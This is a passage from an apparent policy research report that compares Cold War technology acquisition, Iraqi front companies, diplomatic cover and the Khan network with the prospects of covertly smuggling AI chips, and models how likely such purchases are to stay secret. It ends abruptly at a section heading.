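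Some claims from the period were much larger than the official statistics could support. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* reported that Western technology had saved the Soviet Union more than $100 billion in military research and development. The VPK's own reports counted savings of 1.4 billion rubles in research costs from 1976 to 1980, or about $2.2 billion at the conversion rate the Office of the Secretary of Defense used for similar savings. The larger figure includes legal as well as illegal transfers and probably covers a longer period, but those differences would have to account for a roughly 45-fold gap. The VPK figure may also be biased, because Soviet managers had reason to exaggerate savings and the totals probably left out capital costs.

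These disputes bear more on the savings and the technological gap than on the basic division of labor. An official who wanted to alarm Western governments about Soviet spies had little reason to say that private traders handled most of the bulk supply.

### What East Germany's buyers obtained

The East German evidence is stronger in one respect, because historians have read the buyers' own files. East Germany's secret police, the Ministry for State Security or Stasi, wrote them for internal use and lost control of them when the state collapsed. Harvard Magazine's *The Seductions of Snooping* reports that the historian Kristie Macrakis worked intermittently through thousands of the files over eight years. The files have biases, though, since agents and their supervisors wanted to look competent.

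East Germany began a crash program in microelectronics in 1977. Its factories were aging, it owed large debts to the West, and a Western embargo kept it from buying the best equipment openly. The Stasi worked with KoKo (Commercial Coordination), a secretive state trading organization that raised foreign currency and bought embargoed goods. Alexander Schalck-Golodkowski ran KoKo, and state-owned companies handled much of the trade.

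Zatlin follows one of their most successful buyers, Gerhardt Ronneberger, an electrical engineer whom the Stasi recruited in 1965. From 1978 he held a senior position in the state company that traded in electronics. His deals with Western and Asian suppliers give an idea of the quantities involved.

| Year | Goods | Quantity | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Silicon wafers | 15,855 | 660,000 West German marks |
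| 1985 | Semiconductors and a computer monitor | 3,000 semiconductors | 60,000 West German marks |
| 1985 | 64-kilobit chips from South Korea (under negotiation) | 50,000 | 135,000 to 160,000 East German marks |
| 1985 | Toshiba's equipment and know-how for 256-kilobit memory chips | One production process | 25 million West German marks |

The first delivery, which included semiconductors and a monitor, crossed into East Germany at night in a camper van. The van caught fire while the driver slept at a hotel in Erfurt, and about 250,000 marks' worth of the cargo burned. The semiconductors and monitor cost less than $20,000 at the exchange rate of the time, which would not buy one H100 today. They came from a West German businessman and politician who thought such sales were profitable and good for relations between the two Germanys.

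In the South Korean talks, the East German state wanted ordinary chips in bulk rather than secret technology. The commercial manufacturer offered them at about half the price of East German chips and was willing to print an East German company's name on them. One of Ronneberger's colleagues admitted during the talks that the purchase was mainly meant to save face before the Politburo, the country's ruling body.

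Ronneberger paid 30 to 80 percent above the usual price for embargoed goods, according to Macrakis, as cited by Zatlin. These premiums fall between the markups of 28 and 106 percent in two AI chip smuggling deals on Epoch AI's list. The markets are four decades apart and involve different products, so the similarity may be a coincidence. The comparison provides no evidence that an intelligence service could get embargoed goods for less than a private buyer.

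The deal with Toshiba was probably Ronneberger's greatest success, and it also depended on a willing seller. Toshiba supplied equipment, knowledge and attentive customer service. In 1987 the CIA revealed that the company had sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could make submarine propellers quieter. Fearing another scandal, Toshiba offered to refund 95 percent of East Germany's payment if its partners there destroyed the evidence, including the chip designs. Ronneberger destroyed copies in front of Toshiba's representatives and kept the originals.

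Through the deception, East Germany kept a design it already had but lost Toshiba's help, which an inexperienced chipmaker needed at least as much as the design.

### Why the chip industries still fell behind

East Germany could often obtain a Western chip or machine, but its industry struggled to achieve reliable mass production with it. A 1977 comparison for the party leadership put the country six to seven years behind the world's leaders in memory chips and microprocessors. By 1988, after about 14 billion marks of investment, specialists still estimated a lag of five to seven years.

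Even with Toshiba's technology, East Germany struggled to manufacture chips. Chip factories need extremely clean rooms, pure materials and many precisely adjusted machines, and shortages in the planned economy repeatedly interrupted supplies. When officials showed Gorbachev their first one-megabit chip, he asked when mass production would begin, and they hurried him away. According to Zatlin, a 256-kilobit chip cost East Germany more than 566 of its own marks to make, without counting hidden subsidies. That was at least ten times the price of similar chips in Western Europe, which sold for the equivalent of 18 to 54 marks.

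Soviet factories had the same trouble on a larger scale. CIA's *Longer Leadtimes* attributes part of it to the practice of copying. Soviet engineers could study an imported machine and see what its designers had done, but because they had not designed it themselves, they were poorly prepared to develop it further. By the time they had a copy in production, Western companies had usually moved on to the next generation.

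Copying also became harder as chips became more complex. Soviet engineers had made a modified version of Intel's 8080A processor and given it a similar part number. The Office of the Secretary of Defense predicted in 1985 that to copy newer circuits, Soviet engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, understand how these fitted together and master more difficult production steps. In the late 1980s, East German specialists found that reverse-engineering the newest memory chips took more effort than designing their own.

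Macrakis sees a similar turning point. East Germany had successfully copied IBM's leading mainframe of the 1960s, but its one-megabit chip required far more agents and embargoed goods. OODA Loop quotes her calling the computer effort "a fiasco." The Soviet Union had also encouraged its allies to build a joint series of computers based on Western models. *Vorbild und Klassenfeind* (Donig, 2009) describes the hope behind the project, which was to overtake the West without catching up first.

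Jungle World reports that a secret study by East German economists judged the billions spent on the memory chip not worthwhile, because other branches of electronics went short. Secrecy made work in the factories harder. Buthmann, a historian of the optics and chip equipment company Carl Zeiss Jena, describes how the Stasi imposed restrictive rules in the plant to hide embargoed purchases.

Espionage did bring some economic benefit. The economists Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson linked the flow of information from Stasi informants to productivity in different East German industries. In their simulations, the average productivity gap between East and West Germany would have been 9.5 percent larger without industrial espionage, according to BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage*. A gap of 50 percent, for example, would have grown to about 55 percent. Industries that were already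 fairly close to Western standards gained the most. Most of the benefit came from a few high-quality pieces of information, which fits the Soviet pattern, where a small share of acquisitions was far more useful than the rest.

### From one sample to thousands of working chips

An agent who obtains one design can help a factory make a million copies, and a production machine can process wafers for years. This is why the Soviet Union could benefit so much from small deliveries, and why 2,500 machines in ten years mattered to an entire industry.

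Finished AI chips cannot be multiplied in this way. To get 100,000 accelerators, a program must smuggle all 100,000. Stealing the design would not solve the problem either. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, compared with several thousand in Intel's 8080A, and China's main difficulty is making such chips in quantity. A stolen design might help Huawei improve its own products, but it would not give the company access to TSMC's factories.

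On the other hand, someone who buys finished accelerators doesn't have to mass-produce chips, which East Germany failed to do with the memory chips it copied. TSMC has already made the chips, and Nvidia and its partners have already tested them. The buyer still has to connect thousands of them and keep them running, but Chinese companies have plenty of experience with that. East Germany's failure is therefore weak evidence about whether China could assemble a cluster from smuggled Nvidia hardware.

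The Soviet trade in finished circuits involved far more chips than any AI cluster, but they were cheap and common, like most of the chips in Russian missiles today. The 50,000 chips in the South Korean offer would have cost at most 160,000 East German marks. At about $31,250 each, the average in the Supermicro case, 50,000 AI chips would cost nearly $1.6 billion.

Large computers are a better comparison. They were expensive, came from few manufacturers and needed skilled staff. The known diversions involved single machines or small batches, such as Mueller's seven VAX computers. According to Weiss, the Soviet Union never obtained supercomputer designs through Line X. Sagdeev considered the lack of a Soviet-made supercomputer the clearest sign of his country's backwardness. Some diversions surely escaped notice, but no public evidence suggests that either government secretly acquired thousands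 of leading Western computers.

Commercial smugglers of AI chips already appear to have handled more valuable goods in one year than the Soviet program did in an average year. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that the Soviet Union had diverted high technology worth "perhaps billions of dollars" over two decades. If the total was $5 billion, the average was $250 million a year, or about $1.25 billion when multiplied by five to adjust for inflation. Epoch's median estimate is that 280,000 AI chips were smuggled in 2025. At $31,000 each, they would be worth roughly $8.7 billion.

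Today's traders can divert goods from a much larger market than the KGB could, and a single server can cost several hundred thousand dollars. They are therefore not necessarily more capable than the KGB was. An intelligence service that used the same brokers today would have those advantages too.

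## State-owned front companies and diplomatic cover

A government can own the company that places the orders instead of hiring brokers. Such a front company buys in its own name to hide the real buyer, and a state can found one or secretly take over an existing business. A government can also use its embassies, whose staff and official mail have legal protections that traders lack. A front company mainly helps persuade a manufacturer to sell, while diplomatic protection matters more afterwards, when people, money and goods cross borders.

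### What state ownership can give a front

Many shell companies in smuggling cases have little money, no history and no other business, but a state can give its own front company much more. Iraq's purchases in the 1980s are the best-documented example, because UN inspectors, British investigators and German courts examined them after the Gulf War of 1991.

One advantage was access to credit. Iraq owed large debts after its war with Iran, but it controlled a great deal of oil. UNMOVIC's *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005), a history by UN weapons inspectors, notes that foreign suppliers saw the government as a solid business partner. The Atlanta branch of BNL, an Italian state-owned bank, gave Iraq $2.16 billion in credits without its headquarters' permission, according to exportcontrols.info, a collection of case studies by the Institute for Science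 and International Security. Iraq's fronts used this money for many of their purchases. Without adjusting for inflation, the same sum would buy about 69,000 AI chips at $31,250 each, the average price in the Supermicro case.

State funding also lets a front company cultivate a supplier for longer than a broker with a loan to repay usually can. One Iraqi centrifuge expert said in 1993 that his colleagues would ask a new supplier for a few samples, then a few more, before committing to a larger project. Iraq often started with profitable legal trade and waited for the supplier to depend on it.

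A company with a real business makes a more convincing front than a shell company. Huawei's alleged intermediary Sophgo, for example, designed its own chips. Iraq also used real organizations as cover. Its state oil refining body handled contracts for the chemical weapons program, and its ministries of agriculture and health bought laboratory equipment that ended up in the biological weapons program. This cover worked because foreign suppliers could still sell to Iraqi civilians. Similar cover would help China less, because the American controls on the most advanced chips apply to the whole country.

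Finally, a state can protect its buyers at home. The Washington Times (2004), citing a CIA account, reported that Iraqi intelligence agents took over border crossings from customs officials and supervised arms shipments from Jordan and Syria. In China this advantage is currently small, because private chip smugglers already face no penalties under Chinese law. It would grow if an agreement required China to ban undeclared imports, because private traders would then risk arrest at home.

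### Matrix Churchill

Iraq went beyond founding shell companies when it secretly took control of Matrix Churchill, a leading British machine tool maker that had recently been close to bankruptcy, in October 1987. According to exportcontrols.info's *Matrix Churchill Group*, a London-based holding company, TDG, owned 89 percent of the firm that made the purchase, and an Iraqi trading company that claimed to be private owned TDG. Safa al Habobi, who ran an Iraqi weapons establishment, became chairman. Matrix Churchill told the public that European and Middle Eastern investors had bought it.

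The company's machines could make car parts as well as artillery shells, so it could describe its exports as civilian. By 1989 it had annual sales of about £40 million, including more than £10 million to Iraq, and was close to becoming Britain's largest machine tool maker. It also made centrifuge parts for Iraq's uranium enrichment program in its own workshops. A subsidiary in Ohio, which Iraq acquired on the same day, found North American suppliers for Iraqi customers and had received more than 180 inquiries by 1990.

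Iraq used private middlemen at the same time, and a comparison suggests what each channel was good for.

| Channel | Goods | Quantity or value |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix Churchill in Britain | Centrifuge components | Over 600 pieces |
| Matrix Churchill in Britain | Machine tools that inspectors had found by the end of 1992 | 150 |
| Matrix Churchill in Ohio | Glass fiber plant | Contract worth $14.75 million |
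| Private middleman | High-strength steel for centrifuges | 100 tonnes |
| Chains of brokers, some with false end-user certificates | Ingredients for chemical weapons | Over 1,000 tons |

The companies Iraq owned supplied machines, custom parts and introductions. Iraq also secretly bought half of the German company H+H Metalform, through which it recruited three engineers who gave it classified centrifuge designs. The heaviest goods came through private middlemen, as they had in the Soviet case. The Austrian manufacturer of the steel believed the middleman was buying for Pakistan, and the shipment needed no export license because of a gap in Austrian law.

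The companies Iraq owned also seem to have been cheaper than independent ones. TDG usually charged a 5 percent commission. A. Q. Khan, who led Pakistan's centrifuge program, told a newspaper in 1999 that the foreign fronts he used charged 15 to 25 percent. The comparison is rough because the two countries bought different things and Iraq also had to pay for the companies themselves.

Iraq's centrifuge program advanced quickly with this help. By 1990 it was close to being able to build centrifuges and link them in a small group, but Iraq had not produced a weapon when its invasion of Kuwait led to an embargo. The American government closed the Ohio subsidiary that autumn. Prosecutors decided they could not prove the subsidiary had broken export laws.

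The British government had known much of this all along. Two of Matrix Churchill's senior officials were informing British intelligence, but the government still approved most of the exports, partly to protect its sources and partly because it feared other European countries would take the business. When prosecutors later charged the company's officials with deceiving the licensing authorities, the defense showed that the government had known the real purpose of the exports, and the case collapsed in November 1992. Because the government knew about the front and let it operate, the quantities Iraq obtained are poor evidence of what a front can buy undetected.

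A large, genuine company also employs many people who owe its secret owner no loyalty. Iraq needed Matrix Churchill's British managers to run the company, and they were the source of the leak.

For a rough estimate, suppose a cloud company acting as a similar front secretly passed on a quarter of the chips it bought, about the share of Matrix Churchill's sales that went to Iraq. To supply 100,000 chips, it would have to buy 400,000, at a cost of $12.5 billion ($31,250 each). It could rent out the other 300,000 and recover much of the money over several years. Few private smugglers could finance this, so state credit would matter.

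But the company would have to buy nearly three times as many chips as Megaspeed, which came under American investigation within roughly a year of its founding. Passing on a larger share of its chips would let the company buy fewer, but more servers would be missing when someone checked the data center.

### Why states often buy through private brokers

Iraq's purchases worked only if no one in authority objected to the owner. In 1989 TDG and a partner bought a former aircraft factory in Northern Ireland that could make carbon fiber parts. Their company, Canira, applied for public aid. When the British government learned who the shareholders were, it moved to block the aid because it suspected Iraq wanted the technology for missiles. TDG soon decided to sell its share.

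State ownership can also prevent a seller from dealing directly with a buyer. In early 2003 the Russian state arms exporter Rosoboronexport negotiated with Iraq, which was under UN sanctions. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, recovered Iraqi documents about the talks. According to these documents, Rosoboronexport's executives insisted on using a third country and false end-user certificates because a government agency could not supply Iraq directly.

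Ownership alone can stop a sale of AI chips, because the United States requires a license to sell them to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips are delivered. A Chinese state company would therefore have to hide its parent, so it could not openly use a state guarantee to borrow money or to reassure Nvidia.

A private broker can buy for a state program without having a state owner to conceal. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Sidestepping Sanctions*, after Pakistan tested a nuclear device in 1998, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to nearly 100 organizations in the country's nuclear and missile programs, most of them state-controlled. From 2014, the department also began to list private trading and logistics companies that bought for them. American prosecutors accuse a Canada-based businessman of running a procurement network of this kind from 2003 to 2019, according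 to the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn*.

Iran has relied on private brokers for even longer. American prosecutors allege that Emily Liu, a Chinese national, and three partners obtained thousands of American electronic components from 2007 onward for two Iranian companies, one of which makes missile guidance systems and radars. After the US Treasury sanctioned Liu and three of her companies in 2017, two of the companies dissolved and her brother-in-law later set up a new one in Hong Kong, according to the Wisconsin Project's *A New Game of Whack-a-Mole*. The United States has since begun to restrict sales to any company at certain addresses there. More than 1,400 companies shared the first 16 addresses on its list, one of which was in Turkey.

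Such networks survive because each company is easy to replace, but this also limits what they can buy. A new company with a rented address can order electronic components that thousands of other firms use, but it would have trouble explaining why it needs hundreds of AI servers. Thousands of components over more than 15 years is a small volume, though prosecutors may know of only part of it.

States also stay in the background to preserve deniability. *Trends in Technology Acquisition*, guidance from the nonproliferation research center CNS, finds that Chinese and Russian buyers use fronts to hide their governments' involvement, and that their methods are often less sophisticated than companies assume. The methods may seem unsophisticated partly because well-run fronts are less likely to be exposed.

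A state has to choose between large orders from a few substantial companies, whose exposure would be a serious loss, and small orders from many disposable ones. State ownership helps mainly with the large orders. If a government could build a credible cloud company and hide its ownership, it might obtain tens of thousands of chips that a private shell company could not.

### The law of the diplomatic bag

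Most of the rules on embassies come from the *1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (Centre for International Law, 1961), which has 193 parties according to the United Nations. Under Article 27, an embassy may exchange sealed packages, together called the diplomatic bag, with its government. The packages must carry visible marks and may contain only diplomatic documents or articles for official use, but the host country may not open or detain them. Transit countries must give the bag the same protection.

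The host therefore has no lawful way to check whether a bag contains only what it should. Under older custom, officials who suspected abuse could challenge the courier, and the sending state then had to take the bag back unopened or allow an inspection. The drafters of the Convention debated this option at length and dropped it, as the legal scholar Eileen Denza explains in *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (2009). A later attempt at more detailed rules produced draft articles in 1989, but they never became a treaty. Her commentary *Draft Articles on the Status of the Diplomatic Courier* (Denza, 2020) concludes that the articles' ban on electronic scanning nevertheless reflects what states do, although sniffer dogs are acceptable.

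Consular bags have weaker protection than diplomatic bags. If the host state suspects abuse and the sending state refuses to open the bag, the bag must go back where it came from.

Diplomats have immunity from arrest and criminal trial in the host country, as do an embassy's administrative and technical staff if they are not locals. The host may not enter the embassy or a diplomat's home without consent. But it can expel any diplomat at any time without giving a reason, and it can limit the size of the embassy. The immunity does not cover people outside the embassy, such as a local broker, a shipping agent or an employee of the company that sold the goods.

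Diplomats must still obey local law, and the Convention does not exempt embassies from export controls. An embassy that sent restricted chips home in its diplomatic bag would break the law even though customs officers could not look inside. Denza considers reciprocity an effective sanction, because every government has diplomats abroad who may suffer if it abuses the rules.

### What embassies have helped to buy

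Abuses of the diplomatic bag have involved unusual cargo. In 1964 officials in Rome opened an Egyptian bag and found a drugged man suspected of being a spy. In July 1984 the Soviet Union tried to claim a whole truck as a diplomatic bag. The truck reached the Swiss border with nine tons of cargo, and the Swiss objected that in practice a diplomatic pouch almost never included cartons of more than 450 pounds (about 204 kg), according to Time's *Diplomacy*. The Swiss let the truck continue to the Soviet mission in Geneva, but West German officials later stopped it on its way home.

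After a ten-day standoff, police escorted the Soviet truck to the East German border with its 207 containers unopened, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1984). The Soviets said the containers held radio, electrical and other routine equipment, but nobody verified this. Some West European diplomats thought the dispute was really about paperwork. *Truck reprisal feared* (1984), in The Press, reported that Moscow itself accepted sealed trucks as diplomatic bags and let West European embassies bring in building materials that way.

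Governments seeking weapons technology have used embassies mostly for contacts and payments. Pakistan's centrifuge program began in the 1970s, while A. Q. Khan, who became its most important scientist, was working on a related project in the Netherlands. A recollection published by Lead Pakistan describes a meeting in Islamabad at which diplomats heard that Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto was determined to acquire nuclear technology. One of them, Zahid Said, then returned to his post as a counselor in the Netherlands. The recollection is weak evidence that diplomats bought any parts, but it places a briefed official in the same country as Khan.

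The record of what Pakistan bought is clearer. In 1976 the Dutch company Van Doorne Transmissie supplied 6,200 steel tubes suitable for centrifuges without an export license, according to a law student's article summarized in an American diplomatic cable in the National Security Archive. An earlier account had given the number as 6,500 without naming the supplier, which the student identified. The Wilson Center's *Department of State Telegram 287763 to Embassy Bonn* (1985) indicates that by the mid-1980s American officials believed a Pakistani company, Multinational Inc., was buying for Khan. Agents in West Germany were then trying to get aluminum tubes.

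North Korea gives its diplomats a more visible role. The UN Panel of Experts, which investigated sanctions breaches, traced a network around O Yong Ho, a North Korean diplomat based in Russia. NK News' *Agents in China and Russia help advance North Korean missile development* reports that the panel examined efforts by North Koreans abroad to obtain Kevlar, steel and other materials for weapons.

North Korea's embassy in Syria also helped to sell missile technology to Iraq. By mid-2001, Iraq had signed military contracts worth $10 million with North Korean companies. The Iraq Survey Group found that the embassy organized many of the transactions and carried secure messages. A Syrian company paid the embassy for one contract, of which North Korea had reportedly completed 15 percent. North Korea planned to ship the goods through Syrian ports, and occasionally to fly them when speed or secrecy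 mattered more.

According to a former Iraqi diplomat, Iraqi embassy staff smuggled radar jammers, night-vision devices and small missile parts on weekly charter flights from Moscow through Damascus to Baghdad between 2001 and 2003. Couriers reportedly carried cash and equipment on separate trips every two months. Iraq used a commercial front for missile engines, which were heavier. Ewex, a company in Poland supported by Iraqi intelligence, bought old engines from scrap dealers and sent them through Syria. Iraq obtained about 280 engines from Poland in this period, and many arrived damaged. Polish authorities arrested company officials in 2003.

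North Korea's bulk imports came by sea. One country told the UN Panel of Experts (2019) that North Korea had obtained more than 500,000 barrels (over 60,000 tonnes) of refined petroleum in 2018, though another country questioned the figure. The panel found that much of this trade took place between ships at sea, and an earlier panel report attributed it to an international network of brokers and ship charterers.

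### Could 12,500 servers travel as diplomatic mail?

Holding 100,000 AI chips would take 12,500 servers. At 130 kg each, the servers would weigh 1,625 tonnes before packaging, roughly 180 to 200 times the load on the Soviet truck.

This weight is large but not impossible for diplomatic mail. The State Department OIG's *Inspection of the Bureau of Diplomatic Security's Diplomatic Courier Service* (2022) reports that the American courier service delivers more than 5 million pounds, or about 2,270 tonnes, of classified and sensitive material a year. The servers would weigh about 72 percent as much as one year's deliveries. The service has also sent a modular building to Jerusalem by ship. A single server would be lighter than the 450-pound cartons that the Swiss considered unusual.

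The shipments would still look strange. AFSA, the professional association of American diplomats, counted 103,167 pouches in one year weighing a total of 5,548,257 pounds, an average of about 24 kg each. A server weighs more than five times as much. To finish in two years, the program would have to send 120 servers a week, or almost 16 tonnes. The host country could not open the crates, but it could count them, ask why an embassy was exporting so much equipment, and expel the people responsible. Removing the chips and shipping them without the servers would reduce the weight, but the program would then have to find or build thousands of matching servers at home.

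More importantly, the diplomatic bag protects goods only after someone has bought them. No embassy could plausibly order 12,500 AI servers for its own use, so a front company would still have to convince Nvidia or a distributor that it was a legitimate buyer. The servers would then have to go to the embassy as ordinary commercial freight, with invoices and delivery records. If investigators were watching the front company, they would trace the servers to the embassy and identify the government behind the purchase.

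Even perfect protection from border seizures would increase chip deliveries by only a limited amount. If commercial smugglers lose 10 percent of their chips to seizures, eliminating those losses would increase deliveries by 11 percent. If they lose a third, the increase would be 50 percent. Nobody has measured the true share. Diplomatic mail also cannot help a buyer deceive the seller, and that deception was the decisive step in the largest known cases.

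Diplomatic cover suits people, money and documents much better than servers. An officer with immunity can meet brokers and usually faces nothing worse than expulsion if the host country finds out. Iraq sent cash to its government offices abroad, where officials, most of them connected to its intelligence service, paid brokers without creating the usual paper trail. A contract or bank record fits easily in an ordinary diplomatic pouch. Diplomatic cover could make a network of front companies harder to trace and its members more willing to take risks, which might indirectly increase the volume of smuggled hardware. The servers would still need to travel as ordinary cargo, as they do for private smugglers.

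### Centrifuge parts and AI servers

Analysts who think a state could secretly obtain large numbers of chips may point to countries that secretly obtained nuclear technology. Chips differ from nuclear technology in several ways that affect how well the comparison holds.

| | Parts for weapons programs | AI servers |
|---|---|---|
| Number needed | Thousands of simple parts, or a few machines to make them | 12,500 complete servers for 100,000 chips |
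| Uniqueness | Many have ordinary uses, but a specialist may recognize the specifications | Easy to identify, but lawful for many customers |
| Suppliers | Often many, in different countries | Few chip designers, with many resellers |
| Maintenance | Replacement parts and repair kits | Replacement chips and technical support |

Pakistan's 6,200 tubes were about half as many items as 12,500 servers, a smaller difference than one might expect. But each server costs about $250,000, and a program that buys one cannot copy it. Iran's drone engines show the value of copying. Iran probably acquired no more than 34 German Limbach engines through fronts in the Netherlands and Taiwan in 2005 and 2006, according to leaked American cables cited by the Wisconsin Project. By 2011 an Iranian company was advertising copies.

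An AI server is easier to identify than a steel tube because it has essentially one kind of use, but it is not necessarily harder to buy. Cloud companies order the same servers in huge numbers, so a large order from a credible company looks normal, whereas even a small order for centrifuge steel can alarm an informed supplier. Officials running a covert AI program would therefore have to worry more about making the buyer look credible than about hiding what they were buying.

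Iraq could choose among many suppliers. UNMOVIC identified more than 200 that had provided important goods for Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programs. When some countries tightened their controls in the 1980s, Iraq moved much of its buying to countries that had not. The controls still limited what it could buy, and it failed to obtain fermentation equipment for a dedicated biological weapons plant. A buyer of AI chips can also change resellers or countries, but the chips still come mainly from Nvidia, which can stop supplying a suspicious customer in any country.

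Covert programs also have to replace equipment that breaks. *Detecting the Barrage Approach to Illicit Procurement* (Albright, Brannan and Scheel, 2009) describes how, in late 2006, a large European maker of vacuum pumps noticed trading companies in Pakistan and Dubai asking for pumps and repair kits. Its export control office suspected that they were for Pakistan's centrifuges and ignored the requests. A secret AI cluster would also need spare parts, and each new purchase would give suppliers another chance to notice it.

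Iraq tried to reduce this risk by buying more than it needed and storing the rest. If 5 percent of an AI cluster's chips failed each year, a program that started with 100,000 would have about 81,000 working chips after four years. To have 100,000 then without buying more, it would need to start with almost 123,000, or about 15,300 servers instead of 12,500.

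## What the need for secrecy costs a state buyer

A commercial smuggler has to avoid arrest until the customer pays. In the Supermicro case, American prosecutors announced charges almost a year after many of the servers had allegedly gone to China. Even if the remaining defendants go to prison, the Chinese buyers will probably keep the servers.

A government with a covert program has to hide the purchase, the chips and the work they do, possibly for as long as the program runs. If another party finds out, the agreement may collapse, and the other side may restart its own AI development and may also retaliate. The Iran Primer's *Israeli Sabotage of Iran’s Nuclear Program* lists what Israel allegedly did to a program it had discovered: cyberattacks, a raid in 2018, explosions at a centrifuge plant in 2020 and 2021, and killings of nuclear scientists, five of them between 2010 and 2020. China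 could defend itself much better than Iran, so a rival would probably be more hesitant to attack it, but a government planning a covert program could not count on restraint.

### The odds of a hundred quiet deals

Suppose that each purchase has a probability p of exposing the program, and that the purchases are independent, so trouble in one makes trouble in another no more likely. The probability that n purchases all stay secret is then

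(1 − p)^n

If each deal has a 1 percent chance of exposure, the probability that 100 deals all stay secret is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. The table applies this formula to a program buying 100,000 chips in deals of different sizes.

| Chips per deal | Deals needed | Secret if p = 0.1% | Secret if p = 1% | Secret if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 99% | 90% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.6% |
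| 200 | 500 | 61% | 0.7% | almost never |

In 2024, one grey market seller typically sold 200 chips per deal. Larger deals attract more attention, so p, the risk per deal, would rise with size, making them less safe than the table suggests. Ten deals with a 1 percent risk each have a combined risk of 9.6 percent. Replacing them with one deal ten times as large is safer only if that deal's risk is below 9.6 percent.

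Nobody has measured p, the chance that a given deal is detected. Epoch AI's median detection rate of 25 percent is a poor substitute because it describes the whole trade, including careless sellers. If that rate applied to each deal, a buyer would have only about a 6 percent chance of keeping ten deals secret.

By the same formula, a buyer's tolerance for risk limits volume. If each deal carries a 1 percent risk of detection, a trader who accepts a 50 percent chance of getting caught can make 68 deals, while a government that wants to be 90 percent sure of secrecy can make ten. At 1,000 chips per deal, the trader gets 68,000 chips and the government 10,000. To match the trader without accepting more overall risk, the government would have to reduce p, the risk per deal, to about 0.15 percent.

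The risk of exposure continues after the last delivery, because people who know about the chips can still talk. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes 2016) models this kind of risk. If N people know a secret and each has a chance r of giving it away in a year, the probability of exposure within t years is 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − r)^N. The paper estimates r from three American scandals. The National Security Agency's mass surveillance of internet users, exposed after about six years, gave roughly 4 in a million, assuming all 30,000 employees knew. The FBI's use of unreliable forensic methods, known to about 500 people and exposed after about six years, gave 245 in a million.

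A covert program with 1,000 informed people would have a 2 percent chance of exposure within five years at the lower rate and a 66 percent chance at the higher rate. Grimes concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people quickly become untenable, but over five years only the higher rate supports this. Both rates are estimated only from secrets that got out, which overstates how often people leak, and from deliberately generous headcounts, which understates it. The model covers only leaks by insiders, so detection by spies, satellites or customs officers would add to the risk.

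### Shared brokers, separate cells and a single defector

Real deals are rarely independent, because they share brokers, banks and shipping companies. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a foreign intelligence service is already watching the network. If it is, each deal has a 2 percent chance of exposure, and if it isn't, the deals carry no risk. The average risk is still 1 percent per deal, but the chance that all 100 stay secret is 57 percent, compared with 37 percent if the deals were independent. Shared links improve the odds of complete secrecy, but they also make failure worse, since a service that watches a shared broker can learn about many deals at once.

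A government can limit the damage by splitting its network into compartments whose members know nothing about the other compartments. With ten compartments making ten deals each, the chance that none is exposed is still only 37 percent, but investigators who uncover one compartment find 10,000 chips instead of 100,000. A smuggling business could survive that loss, but if a government has signed an agreement, one exposed compartment may be enough to reveal that it broke the agreement, unless investigators fail to connect the compartment with the state.

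If only one in five exposed deals leads back to the government, the chance that its role stays hidden is (1 − 0.01 × 0.2)^100, or 82 percent. This is a good reason to buy through private brokers, whose exposure looks like ordinary commercial smuggling. Brokers would help less under an agreement, because the other parties would want to know where the chips had gone regardless of who bought them.

Someone above the compartments also has to pay the bills and plan the cluster. If five officials know the whole plan and each has a 1 percent chance of defecting in any year, the chance that none defects in five years is 78 percent. Multiplying this by the 82 percent for the deals gives an overall chance of 64 percent. One defector at that level can expose compartments that were kept separate for years, as Vetrov did at the KGB.

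### Discoveries that reach back in time

A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani centrifuge scientist, also sold nuclear technology to other governments. In 1987 he offered Iran centrifuge designs and a starter kit of parts for $3 million. According to Treverton and Arms in *The father of Iran's nuclear programme*, the CIA had learned of the sale by 1989, but American analysts thought it was a one-off or had produced no results. International inspectors later established that Khan had remained Iran's main nuclear supplier throughout the 1990s.

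Libya, another customer, gave up its nuclear weapons program in 2003, which led to further discoveries about the network and the arrest of many of its key members, including Khan (Albright and Hinderstein 2005). Even a deal that has stayed secret for a decade can be exposed when another customer changes sides.

Late discovery did not undo what the network had already done. Albright and Hinderstein think that without the network, Iran probably could not have enriched uranium with centrifuges. A covert AI program might likewise train the model it wanted before anyone found its suppliers. But inspectors would still learn from invoices and shipping records how many chips to look for, and a government that planned to use its cluster for years would have to worry about every past purchase.

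Destroying the records may not preserve secrecy. After Swiss investigators began looking into a family that supplied Khan, the Swiss government, under American pressure, secretly ordered most of the evidence destroyed, about 900,000 files on more than 80 computer drives. Copies turned up in archives the government had overlooked, and other governments and international inspectors also had copies. Prosecutors recovered enough to rebuild the case.

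### The Tinner family

The family in that case was Friedrich Tinner, an engineer who had known Khan since the 1970s, and his sons Urs and Marco. They supplied Khan's network with parts and expertise, then worked for the CIA. Albright and Rietz's *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* describes a $1 million contract of June 18, 2003 between the family and a CIA front company. The CIA also paid them a daily rate and fees for special tasks, including selling the agency goods they had made for Khan's network.

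Accounts differ on when Urs began working with the CIA. Media reports say 2000 or 2001, while his father's testimony suggested 2003. If the media reports are right, the CIA had a source among the network's main suppliers for at least two years before the network collapsed.

Judges presented evidence that 22.5 million of the 25.6 million Swiss francs the Tinner family received came from Khan's deputy, B. S. A. Tahir. But by 2003 Tahir was having trouble paying, and the court concluded that the Tinners had cooperated with the Americans mainly because they feared the consequences of refusing and wanted money. High pay had not made them very loyal. Albright and Rietz count more than 50 key people in the network, each of whom might have faced a similar choice.

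The case is better evidence about governments that buy from a private network, as Libya did, than about states that run their own procurement, because buyers cannot choose or supervise the network's members. Albright and Rietz believe that Khan sold to Iran and Libya without his government's authority, although he later claimed he had followed orders. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Eli Lake’s New Report and the Inadvertent Conflation of Sources* points out that the Tinners also had reasons to exaggerate their help to the CIA while Switzerland was prosecuting them.

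### Altered parts for Iran

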